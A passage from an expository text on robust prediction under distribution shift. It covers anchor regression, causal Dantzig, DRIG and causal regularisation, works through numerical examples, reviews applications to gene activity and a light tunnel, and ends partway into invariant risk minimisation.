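If b equals β, the first term is zero and the risk is the variance of ξ in every environment. For any other b, some environments shift X enough to make the first term, and therefore the risk, arbitrarily large. Only the causal coefficients have a finite worst-case risk, and Bühlmann suggests thinking of causality itself as the solution to such a worst-case problem.

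Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, extend the argument beyond linear functions. Write f for the causal function and g for any other predictor. The risk of g in an environment is

E[(Y − g(X))²] = E[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2E[ξ(f(X) − g(X))].

The middle term is the same in every distribution and is the whole risk of f. The first term is never negative, so g can have lower risk than f only through the last term, which requires the predictors to carry information about ξ. The symptom in the two-variable example carries such information because it inherits the noise N from Y. A hidden confounder can also make the predictors informative about ξ.

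The shifts don't have to be large to remove this opportunity. If one hospital's software fills in the symptom field at random, the last term is zero and every predictor has a risk of at least 1 at that hospital. The predictor that uses only X1 has a risk of exactly 1 everywhere, so no predictor has a lower worst-case risk. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that the causal function is optimal in the worst case if the covariates are independent of the hidden variables in even one environment.

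*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) applies similar reasoning to any invariant set, causal or not. For every possible distribution, the proof constructs a second one in which the variables outside the set are independent of everything else and so cannot help predict the outcome. The best predictor based on the set therefore minimises the worst-case risk over all distributions that preserve the relation between the set and the outcome.

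### The price of full protection

Least squares minimises risk on the training distribution, so the causal coefficients can never have a lower risk there. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2019), in *Anchor regression*, point out that the difference in risk can be large and that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily strong. For example, a hospital's thermometers may read half a degree too high, but not fifty degrees.

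Christiansen and colleagues show that if a predictor g has a worst-case risk no higher than that of the causal function f, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the variance of ξ in every environment. So the less of the outcome the causes explain, the more room there is for improvement. They also show that a predictor that is optimal for one set of shifts can do worse than the causal function if the real shifts fall outside that set. Anyone who departs from the causal coefficients is therefore assuming something about how far, and in which directions, future environments will shift.

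### How anchor regression limits the shifts

Anchor regression bases that assumption on the differences in the training data. It needs an observed variable A, the anchor, which nothing else in the system influences. (This A is unrelated to training environment A.) The anchor could be a hospital label, a date or an experimental batch. Only the training data have to include it. For several environments, A is a list of indicator variables, one for each.

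Let Z stand for the predictors X, the outcome Y and the hidden variables H together. The model is linear:

Z ← KZ + ε + LA.

The matrix K contains the effects of these variables on one another, L contains the direct effects of the anchor, and the noise ε is independent of A. All variables have mean zero. The analyst does not need to know K or L, and the system may contain feedback loops.

For given coefficients b, write R = Y − Xb for the residual, and P(R) for the part of it that a linear function of A can predict. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

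E[(R − P(R))²] + γE[P(R)²],

where the analyst sets γ ≥ 0. If the anchor is a hospital label, P(R) is simply the average residual in each hospital. The first term is then the variance of the residuals within hospitals, and the second is γ times the average squared hospital mean. A large γ punishes a predictor that is systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

The main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues equates this objective with a worst-case risk. Replace the anchor's contribution LA by a shift v, so that the test distribution follows Z ← KZ + ε + v. For every b, the objective equals the largest risk over all shifts v that satisfy

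vv′ ≼ γ L E[AA′] L′,

where the symbol ≼ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. In plain terms, the test shifts may point only in directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and their squared size may be up to γ times the average squared size seen there.

To prove this, solve the linear system to write the residual as w′(ε + LA), where the vector w depends on b. Under a shift v, the risk is E[(w′ε)²] + (w′v)². The first term is the part of the training residual that the anchor does not explain. The condition on v means precisely that (w′v)² is at most γE[(w′LA)²], and some allowed shift reaches this limit. The largest risk is therefore the first term plus γ times the part that the anchor explains, which is the objective.

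To compute the estimate, the analyst splits each variable into the part that A predicts and the remainder, multiplies the predicted part by √γ, adds the two back together and runs ordinary least squares. If A is the hospital label and γ = 9, the rescaling triples the distance of each hospital's average from the overall average and leaves the scatter within hospitals unchanged. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the rescaled data as artificial data from a more strongly perturbed world. If there are more predictors than observations, the lasso can replace least squares.

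### The example with a shifted symptom

A variant of the two-variable example shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose the devices that measure the symptom read one unit too high in one training hospital and one unit too low in the other:

- Y ← X1 + N
- X2 ← Y + A + M

Here A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and N and M both have variance 1. As before, the best predictors have the form (1 − b)X1 + bX2, and their error is (1 − b)N − bM − bA. Only the last term depends on the anchor, so the objective is

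(1 − b)² + b² + γb²,

and its minimum is at **b = 1/(2 + γ)**. In a new hospital whose devices are off by an amount with square s, the risk is (1 − b)² + b²(1 + s).

| Predictor | b | s = 0 | s = 1 (as in training) | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3.00 | 25.50 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 11.67 |
| γ = 10 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
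| X1 alone (γ → ∞) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For a shift with s = 10, anchor regression with γ = 10 has a risk of 0.92, the lowest that any linear predictor can reach. The causal predictor has the second-lowest risk, and least squares has a much higher one. For a shift with s = 1, least squares is the best of the four predictors and the causal predictor is the worst.

The advantage over the causal predictor shrinks quickly as γ grows. For shifts up to s = γ, the worst-case risk is 1 − 1/(2 + γ), so the guaranteed gain over X1 alone is 0.33 for γ = 1, 0.08 for γ = 10 and 0.01 for γ = 100. In return, the predictor still beats X1 alone when shifts are well above γ. Its risk reaches 1, the risk of X1 alone, only at s = 2γ + 2. With γ = 10 that is s = 22, more than twice the level it was built for. Least squares beats X1 alone only up to s = 4.

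Invariant causal prediction would return no variables here, because Y has the same distribution in both hospitals. Anchor regression doesn't require choosing the right set of predictors, and it moves weight from X2 to X1 as γ increases. In the original example, invariant causal prediction is more useful than anchor regression. Environments A and B differ in variance but not in their averages, so the anchor penalty is zero for every b and anchor regression gives the pooled least-squares fit whatever γ is.

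### From least squares to instrumental variables

Some values of γ give existing statistical methods. With γ = 0, the objective leaves out differences between environment averages. This is the same as subtracting each environment's average from all the variables and fitting least squares to what remains, which statisticians call partialling out the anchor. With γ = 1, the two parts of the residual have equal weight, so the objective is the ordinary mean squared error. By the theorem, least squares therefore protects against shifts as large as those in training.

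As γ grows without limit, the method first makes the anchor's part of the residual as small as possible. This leads to instrumental variables regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounders. An instrument is a variable that influences the predictors, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. For example, the price of cigarettes could serve as an instrument for the effect of smoking on lung disease. The usual estimator, two-stage least squares, first predicts smoking from the price and then regresses the disease on the predicted smoking. The predicted smoking varies only with the price, so it is unrelated to the confounders.

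An example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues fits this story. Let A be +1 where cigarettes are cheap and −1 where they are expensive, and let H be unrecorded exposure to dust at work:

- X ← A + H + noise
- Y ← X + 2H + noise

H and both noise terms have variance 1, and the causal coefficient is 1. Least squares gives 1.67, because people who smoke more also tend to work in dust. Partialling out the price gives 2, which is further off, because it removes the one source of variation in smoking that is free of confounding. Instrumental variables regression divides the effect of A on Y by its effect on X. Both are 1, so it recovers the causal coefficient.

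The causal coefficient is still not the best for prediction. If smoking shifts by 1.8 in a new region, the causal coefficient has a risk of 5.00, least squares 4.66 and partialling out 6.24. Anchor regression with γ = 5 uses a coefficient of 1.29 and has a risk of 4.28. It minimises the worst-case risk for shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24, in either direction, and its risk stays below that of the causal coefficient for shifts of up to about 3.5.

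Instrumental variables regression identifies all the causal coefficients only if the anchors move the predictors in enough independent ways, which requires at least as many anchor variables as predictors. The symptom example has one anchor and two predictors. Requiring the residual to be unrelated to A forces b to be 0 but does not restrict the weight on X1. The limit of anchor regression has the lowest training risk among all coefficients that meet this condition. That gives X1 a weight of 1, the causal value, because nothing confounds X1 in this example.

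Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) explain in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* that the estimators between least squares and two-stage least squares have been known in econometrics since the 1950s as k-class estimators. Econometricians started from two-stage least squares, whose estimates can vary greatly between samples, and moved towards least squares to make them more stable. Anchor regression starts from least squares and moves towards two-stage least squares to gain robustness.

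### When the anchor acts on the outcome

An anchor that influences Y directly is not a valid instrument, and it also violates the assumption behind invariant causal prediction. The theorem for anchor regression still holds, because it doesn't restrict which variables the anchor influences, but the causal predictor may no longer be the safest one.

A mirror image of the symptom example makes this plain. Suppose the devices now work properly, but one hospital receives sicker patients for reasons unrelated to smoke:

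- Y ← X1 + A + N
- X2 ← Y + M

The error is now (1 − b)(N + A) − bM, and anchor regression gives b = (1 + γ)/(2 + γ). As γ grows, the weight on the symptom approaches 1 and the weight on the cause approaches 0, because the symptom, unlike smoke exposure, reflects the extra severity in a new hospital. When s = 10, predicting from X1 alone has a risk of 11, while predicting from X2 alone has a risk of 1 at every s.

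The same can happen if the anchor acts on a hidden confounder. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compare several predictors in such a system, and the one that uses the true causal effect of X on Y predicts worse than least squares at every size of shift. X is useful there partly because it carries information about the confounder, and the causal coefficient doesn't use that information.

Bühlmann calls the variables that keep a nonzero coefficient as γ → ∞ "diluted causal", because they explain the outcome in a stable way across many perturbations. These variables need not be causes of the outcome. In the mirror example, the only one is an effect of Y. Anchor regression can still improve prediction. In Bühlmann's simulation with ten predictors and an anchor that acts directly on the outcome, anchor regression with γ = 7 predicted substantially better than least squares when the test data amplified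 the anchor's variation tenfold. It did slightly worse when the test data had the same distribution as the training data.

Using a very large γ also requires that some coefficients can cancel the anchor's influence on the residual. If the mirror example had no symptom, no predictor could account for the change in severity, and every predictor's worst-case risk would grow without limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a condition on the covariances of A, X and Y for checking whether such coefficients exist.

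The restriction to directions seen in training is a more serious weakness, because we cannot tell from the training data when it matters. Add a second symptom, X3 ← Y + noise of variance 1, to the first version of the example, and suppose both training hospitals measure it correctly. As γ grows, anchor regression drops X2 but gives X1 and X3 a weight of one half each. If a third hospital measures X3 with an error whose square is 10, anchor regression has a risk of 3 there, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) analyses test shifts that add new directions to those seen in training. Under such shifts, the training data no longer determine the worst-case risk, and the guarantee of anchor regression does not apply.

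### Comparing the two ends

Comparing the model's fits at γ = 0 and γ → ∞ is a useful check on the coefficients. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if the two fits agree, every γ in between gives the same coefficients. If the anchor's influence on the residual can also be cancelled, the risk is the same under every shift in the training directions. If, in addition, the system has no feedback loops, no effects cancel exactly, and some anchor acts on each predictor, the coefficients are the total causal effects of the predictors and there is no hidden confounding. In the symptom example, the weights on X2 differ between the two fits (0.5 and 0), which is a clear warning about that variable.

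They tried a weaker version of this check on gene activity in 13 human tissues. For each target gene, they ranked the other genes by the smallest absolute coefficient each received in anchor regression as γ varied from 0 to 1. The top-ranked genes from one tissue reappeared at the top in other tissues more often than those from an ordinary lasso. The data were difficult, though, as a lasso fitted to one tissue explained on average 37% of the variance in held-out samples from that tissue and none in samples from the others.

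### Choosing γ

An analyst who knows how large future shifts may be can use the theorem to set γ. If a new hospital might differ from the average by three times as much as the training hospitals typically do, γ should be 9. Analysts rarely know this, so there are also ways to choose γ from the data.

One interpretation of the anchor objective does not need a causal model. A predictor has a mean squared error at each value of A, and it can be chosen to keep a high percentile of these errors low, such as the 95th. If X, Y and A are jointly Gaussian, this percentile equals the anchor objective when γ is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is 3.84. For the 99th percentile, γ would be 6.63.

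Real data are rarely Gaussian, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend choosing γ by cross-validation instead. The analyst leaves out whole environments, fits the model on the rest for various γ, and picks the value that minimises a chosen percentile of the errors in the environments left out. They tested this on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using weather variables as predictors and the day as the anchor. For the 90th percentile of the daily errors, which reflects performance on bad days, the best γ was about 2 (the Gaussian rule gives 2.7), and the error was 10% lower than with least squares. For the 5th percentile, which reflects performance on easy days, the best γ was about 0.35.

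Cross-validation assumes that future environments will differ from the training environments about as much as the training environments differ from one another. It can't test a predictor on shifts larger than those in the training data, so choosing a γ well above the cross-validated value remains a matter of judgement.

Small environments also limit the effect of raising γ. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, notes that a small hospital's average residual is partly due to chance, which inflates the penalty even for a predictor with no systematic error. With n patients in each hospital, raising γ can never give systematic errors more than n times the weight of noise. For n = 20, setting γ to 100 has the effect of a γ of about 17.

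### Rare shifts, curved relations and other outcomes

The anchor penalty averages over environments, so it can give too little weight to a large shift that occurs in few of them. In one of Londschien's examples, 90% of the data come from environments that shift the first predictor by 1 in either direction, and 10% from environments that shift the second by 3. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both predictors. γ must be at least 10 to cover the rare shifts. But a γ that large also protects against shifts of 3 in the first predictor, which never occur, and this reduces accuracy in the common environments.

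Londschien's remedy is to average the squared mean residuals over only the worst fraction α of the environments (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts. The penalty still depends only on mean residuals, so an environment does not gain weight just because its outcomes are noisy. The theorem also holds for training environments with different noise levels, but its worst-case risk uses their average noise, so it doesn't bound the risk in an unusually noisy hospital.

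If the shifts follow a Gaussian or similar distribution, the new method estimates the same coefficients as ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ, but with more variance. Londschien tested it on New York taxi fares, training on six million trips from July 2019 and testing on trips from April 2020, during the pandemic, with the pickup zone as anchor. Lowering α and γ together reduced the error in the worst tenth of the zones, while the average error stayed about the same.

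*Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients* (2023) extends the worst-case result to systems whose coefficients are random.

For nonlinear predictors, Bühlmann keeps the objective and replaces Xb with a function fitted by boosting, which adds up many small corrections from a standard algorithm such as a random forest. In simulations with γ = 7, this usually reduced the errors. But when the outcome had a linear component and the test shift was strong, boosted forests had about twice the median error of a plain forest. Forests predict averages of training outcomes, so they cannot follow a linear trend beyond the training range. When each step fitted a linear model and then a forest to its residuals, the median error was 83% lower than with the same combination without the anchor penalty.

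Christiansen and colleagues show that this problem extends beyond forests. Two causal functions can agree on all the training data and differ outside their range, so no method can predict well there without an assumption about how the function continues. Their own method assumes that it continues as a straight line. The theorem for anchor regression in the linear model implicitly makes the same assumption. Rothenhäusler and colleagues expect nonlinear anchor regression to behave similarly but do not describe the shifts it protects against. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) reports that linear and boosted versions of anchor regression reduced squared error by about 1% to 3% on data from some new hospitals.

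Squared error is also poorly suited to some outcomes, such as censored survival times or ordered grades. Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, replace it with the likelihood of the observed outcome. They also replace the ordinary residual with the score residual, which measures how strongly an observation would pull the fitted distribution up or down. Some guarantees no longer hold after these changes. With a strong penalty, the average score residual stays the same when the anchor changes, but the rest of its distribution may not. The method also does not identify causal coefficients, even with a valid instrument.

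Kook and colleagues applied it to house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, leaving out one town at a time. Stronger penalties improved the predictions, up to a point, for Beacon Hill, Back Bay and the North End, where prices were hardest to predict. They made the predictions worse in most of the other towns.

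## What if environments differ in spread and not only in average?

Anchor regression uses only differences between the environments' averages, so in the two-variable example it cannot improve on pooled least squares. But the variances of both predictors differ between A and B, and so do their covariances with Y. Causal Dantzig, DRIG and causal regularisation all use these differences.

### Equal products instead of zero products

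Least squares chooses coefficients that make the expected product of the residual and each predictor zero. The causal coefficients in the example, 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, fail this condition. Their residual is the noise N, and its expected product with X2 is 1, because X2 inherits N from Y. That product is 1 in both environments, though. Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Dantzig*, turn this observation into an estimator. They look for coefficients β such that, for each predictor Xₖ,

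E[Xₖ(Y − Xβ)] is the same in every environment.

They call this condition inner-product invariance. Let G be the matrix of expected products of the predictors with one another, and Z the list of their expected products with Y. Subtracting the condition for A from the condition for B gives

(G_B − G_A)β = Z_B − Z_A.

These are the usual equations for least squares with each moment replaced by its difference between environments. In the example, E[X1²], E[X1X2] and E[X1Y] all equal v, E[X2²] is v + 1 + t, and E[X2Y] is v + 1. From A to B, v rises by 1 and t by 0.75, so the equations are

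- β₁ + β₂ = 1
- β₁ + 1.75β₂ = 1

The only solution is (1, 0), the causal coefficients. Invariant causal prediction also found X1 here, but it had to test every subset of predictors, whereas causal Dantzig solves one linear system.

The method also tolerates hidden confounders. Suppose people in two regions smoke equally much on average, but smoking varies more in the second region. Let H be unrecorded exposure to dust, with variance 1:

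- X ← H + noise, with noise variance 1 in the first region and 4 in the second
- Y ← X + H + noise

E[X²] is 2 in the first region and 5 in the second, while E[XY] is 3 and 6. Least squares gives 1.5 in the first region and 1.2 in the second, both above the causal coefficient of 1. The dust adds 1 to E[XY] in both regions. Causal Dantzig removes this contribution by subtracting the first region's moments from the second's, which gives (6 − 3)/(5 − 2) = 1. Instrumental variables regression with the region as instrument would fail here because both regions have the same averages.

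Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated a larger case with three predictors, one hidden confounder and noise variances of 1 and 4. They estimated coefficients of −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03 from 1,000 observations per environment; the true values were 0, 1 and 0.

### What causal Dantzig needs

This approach requires a stricter assumption about how environments differ. The equations must be linear, and an environment may only add a shift or extra noise to the predictors. The addition must be uncorrelated with the existing noise. No environment may act directly on Y or the hidden confounder. For example, if dust exposure varied more in the second region, its contribution would no longer cancel.

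An intervention on Y causes a similar problem. If the variance of N in the two-variable example rose from 1 in A to 2 in B, the second equation would become β₁ + 2.75β₂ = 2, and the solution would put a weight of 0.57 on the symptom.

If one environment is unperturbed, identifying the causal coefficients also requires every predictor to be perturbed in at least one other environment. If t had stayed at 0.25 in B, both equations would have been β₁ + β₂ = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. Each solution would still predict stably across the training environments and any new environment that perturbs only the same variables, however strongly, in that its residual would have the same distribution in all of them. In the example, the new environment could change smoke exposure but not the symptom's noise.

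With finite samples the main problem is variance. When the environments are similar, G_B − G_A is close to singular, and small errors in it produce large errors in β. A regularised version, meant for weak perturbations or many predictors, picks the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that nearly solve the equations. This idea and the method's name come from the Dantzig selector, a method for regression with many variables.

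Measurement error does less harm here than in ordinary regression. Random error in a predictor pulls its least-squares coefficient towards zero. But if the error has the same distribution in every environment, its effect cancels in the differences between environments.

### DRIG: penalising excess risk

Causal Dantzig aims for the causal coefficients, so it is as cautious as they are. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, propose a compromise called DRIG, short for distributional robustness via invariant gradients. It minimises

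R₀(b) + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Rₑ(b) − R₀(b)),

where Rₑ(b) is the risk of coefficients b in environment e, the weights ωₑ add up to 1, and R₀(b) is the lowest of the risks. The second term penalises a predictor for doing worse elsewhere than in its best environment.

The theory assumes that one environment, the reference environment 0, is the least noisy. Formally, S₀ ≼ Sₑ for every environment e, where Sₑ is the matrix of expected products of the noise terms in e. The reference environment then has the lowest risk for every b. Analysts can check this condition because it is equivalent to the same ordering of the observed second moments of X and Y.

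In the example, A is the reference. With equal weights, the objective for predictors of the form (1 − b)X1 + bX2 is

(1 − b)² + (0.25 + 0.375γ)b².

DRIG therefore acts as if the symptom's noise variance were 0.25 + 0.375γ.

| γ | Noise variance it prepares for | b | Risk in A (t = 0.25) | Risk in B (t = 1) | Risk at t = 4 | Risk in the test environment (t = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 | 64.04 |
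| 1 (pooled ERM) | 0.625 | 0.615 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.66 | 38.02 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4.64 |
| 100 | 37.75 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
| γ → ∞ (X1 alone) | – | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

To prepare for the test environment exactly, γ would have to be 266, and nothing in A and B suggests such a number.

A worst-case theorem states which shifts DRIG covers for a given γ. Suppose a test environment keeps the structural equations and replaces the noise by a random vector u. The DRIG objective equals the largest risk over all u that satisfy

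E[uu′] ≼ S₀ + γ Σₑ ωₑ (Sₑ − S₀).

The proof works like the one for anchor regression, except that the bound now applies to all the noise, not just to a shift. In the example, the variance can grow to 0.25 + 0.375γ for the noise in the symptom and to 1 + 0.5γ for smoke exposure, but it stays at 1 for the noise in Y. Because the bound concerns expected squares, it also covers shifts in the average. With γ = 10, the noise in the symptom could have variance 4, or variance 1 and an average of √3.

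If environments differ only in their averages and one of them is unshifted, DRIG and anchor regression have the same objective. When the spread differs as well, DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction with just two environments, provided the second environment perturbs every variable.

The results depend on where zero is, however. In the earlier example with miscalibrated devices, the errors are +1 and −1, so both hospitals have the same second moments. Causal Dantzig then has no equations to solve, and DRIG gives pooled least squares for every γ. Subtracting one hospital's averages from all the data solves the problem, because the errors become 0 and 2.

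As γ → ∞ with two environments, DRIG approaches causal Dantzig. The limit gives the causal coefficients if the environments perturb all the predictors but not Y or the hidden variables. If the environments also act on Y, independently of their effects on X, the limit is still causal as long as Y affects none of the predictors. If Y does affect some of them, the limit differs from the causal coefficients, as with the weight of 0.57 on the symptom found above when the noise in Y varied. That weight is the right choice for prediction if future environments keep increasing both kinds of noise in the same proportion.

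### When neither environment is the quiet one

Many datasets have no least noisy environment. If the symptom's noise levels in the example are swapped, A has v = 1 and t = 1, while B has v = 2 and t = 0.25. Smoke exposure then varies more in B, but the symptom is noisier in A. Causal Dantzig still gives (1, 0), but DRIG does not, because a large γ favors any predictor with equal risks in A and B, and the risks can be equal because two errors offset each other. For γ ≥ 4, DRIG keeps a weight of 0.36 on the symptom. Its risk is 0.64 in both training environments and more than 13 in the test environment.

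Shen and colleagues prove a version of their theorem under weaker conditions, which allow several environments to have small perturbations if the others have clearly larger ones. They generated 10,000 random cases with no single least noisy environment, and the weaker conditions held in 3,480 of them.

A second line of work started with *Causal Regularization* (Kania and Wit, 2022), which trades risk in the training data against the stability of that risk and proves bounds for finite samples. Its method also needed an unperturbed reference environment and a linear system. Berarducci and colleagues (2026) remove both requirements and assume only two environments with finite second moments.

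Their starting point is the difference between the two risks, R_B(β) − R_A(β), whose quadratic part is given by the matrix G_B − G_A. In the swapped example, this matrix has one positive eigenvalue, 1.69, and one negative, −0.44. The difference therefore has no minimum, only a saddle point at the causal Dantzig solution β\*. They replace each negative eigenvalue by its absolute value, which turns the saddle into a bowl with its lowest point at β\*. If G⁺ is the resulting matrix, the method minimises

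½(R_A(β) + R_B(β)) + (γ/2)(β − β\*)′G⁺(β − β\*).

The solution has a closed form and moves from pooled least squares at γ = 0 to β\* as γ grows. In the swapped example, the weight on the symptom falls to 0.20 at γ = 10 and 0.03 at γ = 100. In the original example, both eigenvalues are positive, and the solution is the same as if the symptom's noise variance were 0.625 + 0.375γ, which gives DRIG's path with γ shifted by one.

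The worst-case guarantee needs no causal model. The risk of a linear predictor depends only on the second moments of X and Y, so bounding those moments also bounds the risk. The perturbation class contains every distribution whose second-moment matrix is at most the training average plus γ/2 times the matrix of the penalty. The bound is sharp because a Gaussian distribution with the largest allowed moments attains it. Berarducci and colleagues apply the method to two environments with different causal graphs, where X2 is an effect of Y in one and a cause of Y in the other.

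Without a structural model, the analyst has to give another reason to expect future environments to resemble the perturbation class. When some eigenvalues are negative, the class also depends on the units of measurement, because rescaling a predictor changes the eigenvalues and their directions.

Interpreting the limit causally requires three separate conditions: the average of Y given its direct causes must be the same linear function in every environment, inner-product invariance must hold for the causal coefficients, and G_B − G_A must be invertible. One example violates these conditions by shifting Y in the second environment. The causal coefficients are (1, 0), but the robust limit is (0.44, −0.92), which puts most of its weight on the second variable, an effect of Y.

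They choose γ by cross-validating the penalty term rather than the prediction error. This criterion measures the distance from β\*, so it favours a large γ unless sampling noise makes β\* hard to estimate. In two of their simulations, the selected value was 30, the largest they tried.

### Predicting gene activity after unseen interventions

Both groups tested their methods on a dataset of RPE1 cells, a line of human retinal cells. Researchers had used CRISPR to disturb one gene at a time and measured gene activity in single cells. Shen and colleagues kept ten highly active genes and predicted one of them from the other nine. They trained on 11,485 undisturbed cells and on ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. The test environments had interventions on other genes, which were absent from the training data. From several hundred such environments,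 they picked the 50 where least squares, fitted to the undisturbed cells, predicted worst.

In those 50 environments, DRIG's worst error fell as γ increased and levelled off above about γ = 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ, but its worst error stayed higher. This suggests that the interventions changed the spread of gene activity as well as its average. Group DRO did worse than both. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* later combined DRIG with its own penalty and obtained the lowest worst-case error in most settings on these data.

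The selection favours robust methods because it keeps only the environments where least squares failed badly. Even so, as γ increased, DRIG's error fell and then rose in some test environments, and rose from the start in others.

The variant DRIG-A uses a few labelled cells from the new environment to set γ and the environment weights, so that the weighted training moments match those of the new data. When Shen and colleagues pooled the 50 environments into one target, DRIG-A and a more flexible variant beat every method that used only training data.

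Berarducci and colleagues used all 417 available test environments, which gives a better idea of the typical case. They trained on the undisturbed cells and on 1,120 cells with interventions on four of the nine predictor genes. Cross-validation chose γ = 1.93. Pooled least squares had the lower error in 75.3% of the test environments, mostly by a small margin, while causal regularisation had larger gains in a few. By their approximate classification, 198 environments belonged to the perturbation class for the chosen γ, so the guarantee did not cover the other 219.

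With only 100 cells from each training environment, the result reversed, and least squares was better in 22.8% of the test environments. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this to the greater sampling error of least squares. That may be right. But the differences between environments are also hard to estimate from 100 cells, and γ was only 0.28, so it is not obvious why the penalty helped so often.

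Shen and colleagues also predicted the heart rates of intensive care patients, training on 784 patients from four American regions. None of the regions was a least noisy reference. DRIG still had a lower error than pooled least squares on patients from a Boston hospital, while anchor regression and group DRO did not. The test set had only 67 patients, however.

### A light tunnel with known causes

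The gene data cannot show whether a method found the right causes, because nobody knows the full causal graph. Berarducci and colleagues therefore used a causal chamber, a physical device built for testing causal methods. Their chamber is a tunnel with a coloured light source, small LEDs, polarisers and light sensors. The outcome was the infrared reading at one sensor. Five of the 17 candidate variables directly cause this reading: the red, green and blue settings of the light source and two nearby LEDs.

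The data comprise 53 environments with 1,000 observations each, and each of the 1,378 pairs of environments served as a separate training set. The model allowed a curved relation for each variable, and a variable counted as selected if its coefficients were jointly significant at the 5% level. Cross-validation chose a positive γ for 857 pairs. On those pairs, the two methods compare as follows.

| Average over 857 pairs | Pooled least squares | Causal regularisation |
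|---|---|---|
| Share of the five causes selected | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Share of the 12 other variables correctly left out | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Share of selected variables that are causes | 0.440 | 0.475 |

Causal regularisation wrongly selected about 3.8 variables per pair instead of 4.3, and it found almost as many true causes. The reported p-value for the reduction in false selections is about 10⁻¹², which overstates the certainty because each environment appears in 52 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The method also had little room to improve on least squares, because the infrared reading has no effects among the other variables, so there was no equivalent of the symptom to distort the pooled fit.

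## How does invariant risk minimisation work?

The methods described so far use variables that already mean something, such as smoke exposure or the activity of a gene. In a photograph, the variables are pixels, and no single pixel shows whether an animal is a cow. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns features from raw inputs and looks for invariance among the learned features.

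### Why choosing among the raw inputs fails

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests subsets of the inputs. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, considers this the method's most serious drawback for images. A cow can appear anywhere in a picture, so no fixed set of pixels has a stable relation to the label. Text has the same problem, because the verdict of a book review can come in any sentence.

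The two-variable example shows the difficulty without images. Suppose the records contain only the sum U = X1 + X2 and the difference W = X1 − X2. Least squares on U alone gives a weight of 0.57 in A and 0.50 in B, and on W alone it gives −0.8 and −0.5, so neither is invariant. Using both also fails, because U and W together carry the same information as X1 and X2, which are not an invariant set. The empty set fails as before. ICP therefore rejects every subset, even though (U + W)/2 equals X1. To find X1, a method has to combine the inputs before it checks for invariance.

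### One classifier that is best everywhere

IRM splits the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the input X into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction (w is called a classifier in regression too). Arjovsky and colleagues call the combination an invariant predictor if, among all classifiers that use Φ, the same w has the lowest risk in every environment. In the example of cows photographed in two countries, one classifier can be the best in both if Φ captures only the animal's shape, but not if Φ also captures the background.

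For squared error and the usual classification loss, the best classifier is the conditional mean of Y given the features. The definition therefore requires that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for every feature value h that the environments share. This is a weaker requirement than that of ICP, which needs the whole conditional distribution of Y to stay the same. Like FAIR, IRM can therefore keep the true causes when the noise in Y has a different variance in each environment. For a yes-or-no outcome the two requirements coincide, because the mean fixes the whole distribution.

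Many methods for domain adaptation, which prepare a model for a particular new environment, look instead for features that themselves have the same distribution everywhere. That would rule out X1 in the example, since its variance is 1 in A and 2 in B. The variance of aX1 + bX2 is (a + b)²v + b²(1 + t), which is larger in B unless a and b are both zero, so the only linear feature that qualifies is a useless one. Arjovsky and colleagues give a case where half the outcomes are positive in one environment and 90% in the other. Matching the features forces the classifier to call the same share positive in both. If that share is half, the classifier can be right at most 60% of the time in the second environment. (Their paper says 20%, which looks like a slip.)

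### From a two-level problem to a penalty

Many representations may allow an invariant predictor, so IRM looks for the one with the lowest risk:

minimise Σₑ R(w∘Φ, e) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every environment e, w minimises R(w̄∘Φ, e) over all classifiers w̄.

w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation, which has to be solved again whenever Φ changes. This is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive a simpler version, IRMv1.

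The first step is to replace the constraints with a penalty for how far w is from the best classifier in each environment. The obvious measure is the squared distance between the two sets of weights, but it is discontinuous. Let Φ produce the features X1 and cX2, where c controls how much of the symptom Φ lets through, and let w be (1, 0), so that the prediction is X1. In environment A, the best weights on these features are 0.2 and 0.8/c, and the squared distance is 0.64 + 0.64/c². The distance is zero at c = 0, which is the value we want, but it grows without limit as c approaches zero. An algorithm that adjusts c in small steps to reduce the penalty would therefore move away from the solution.

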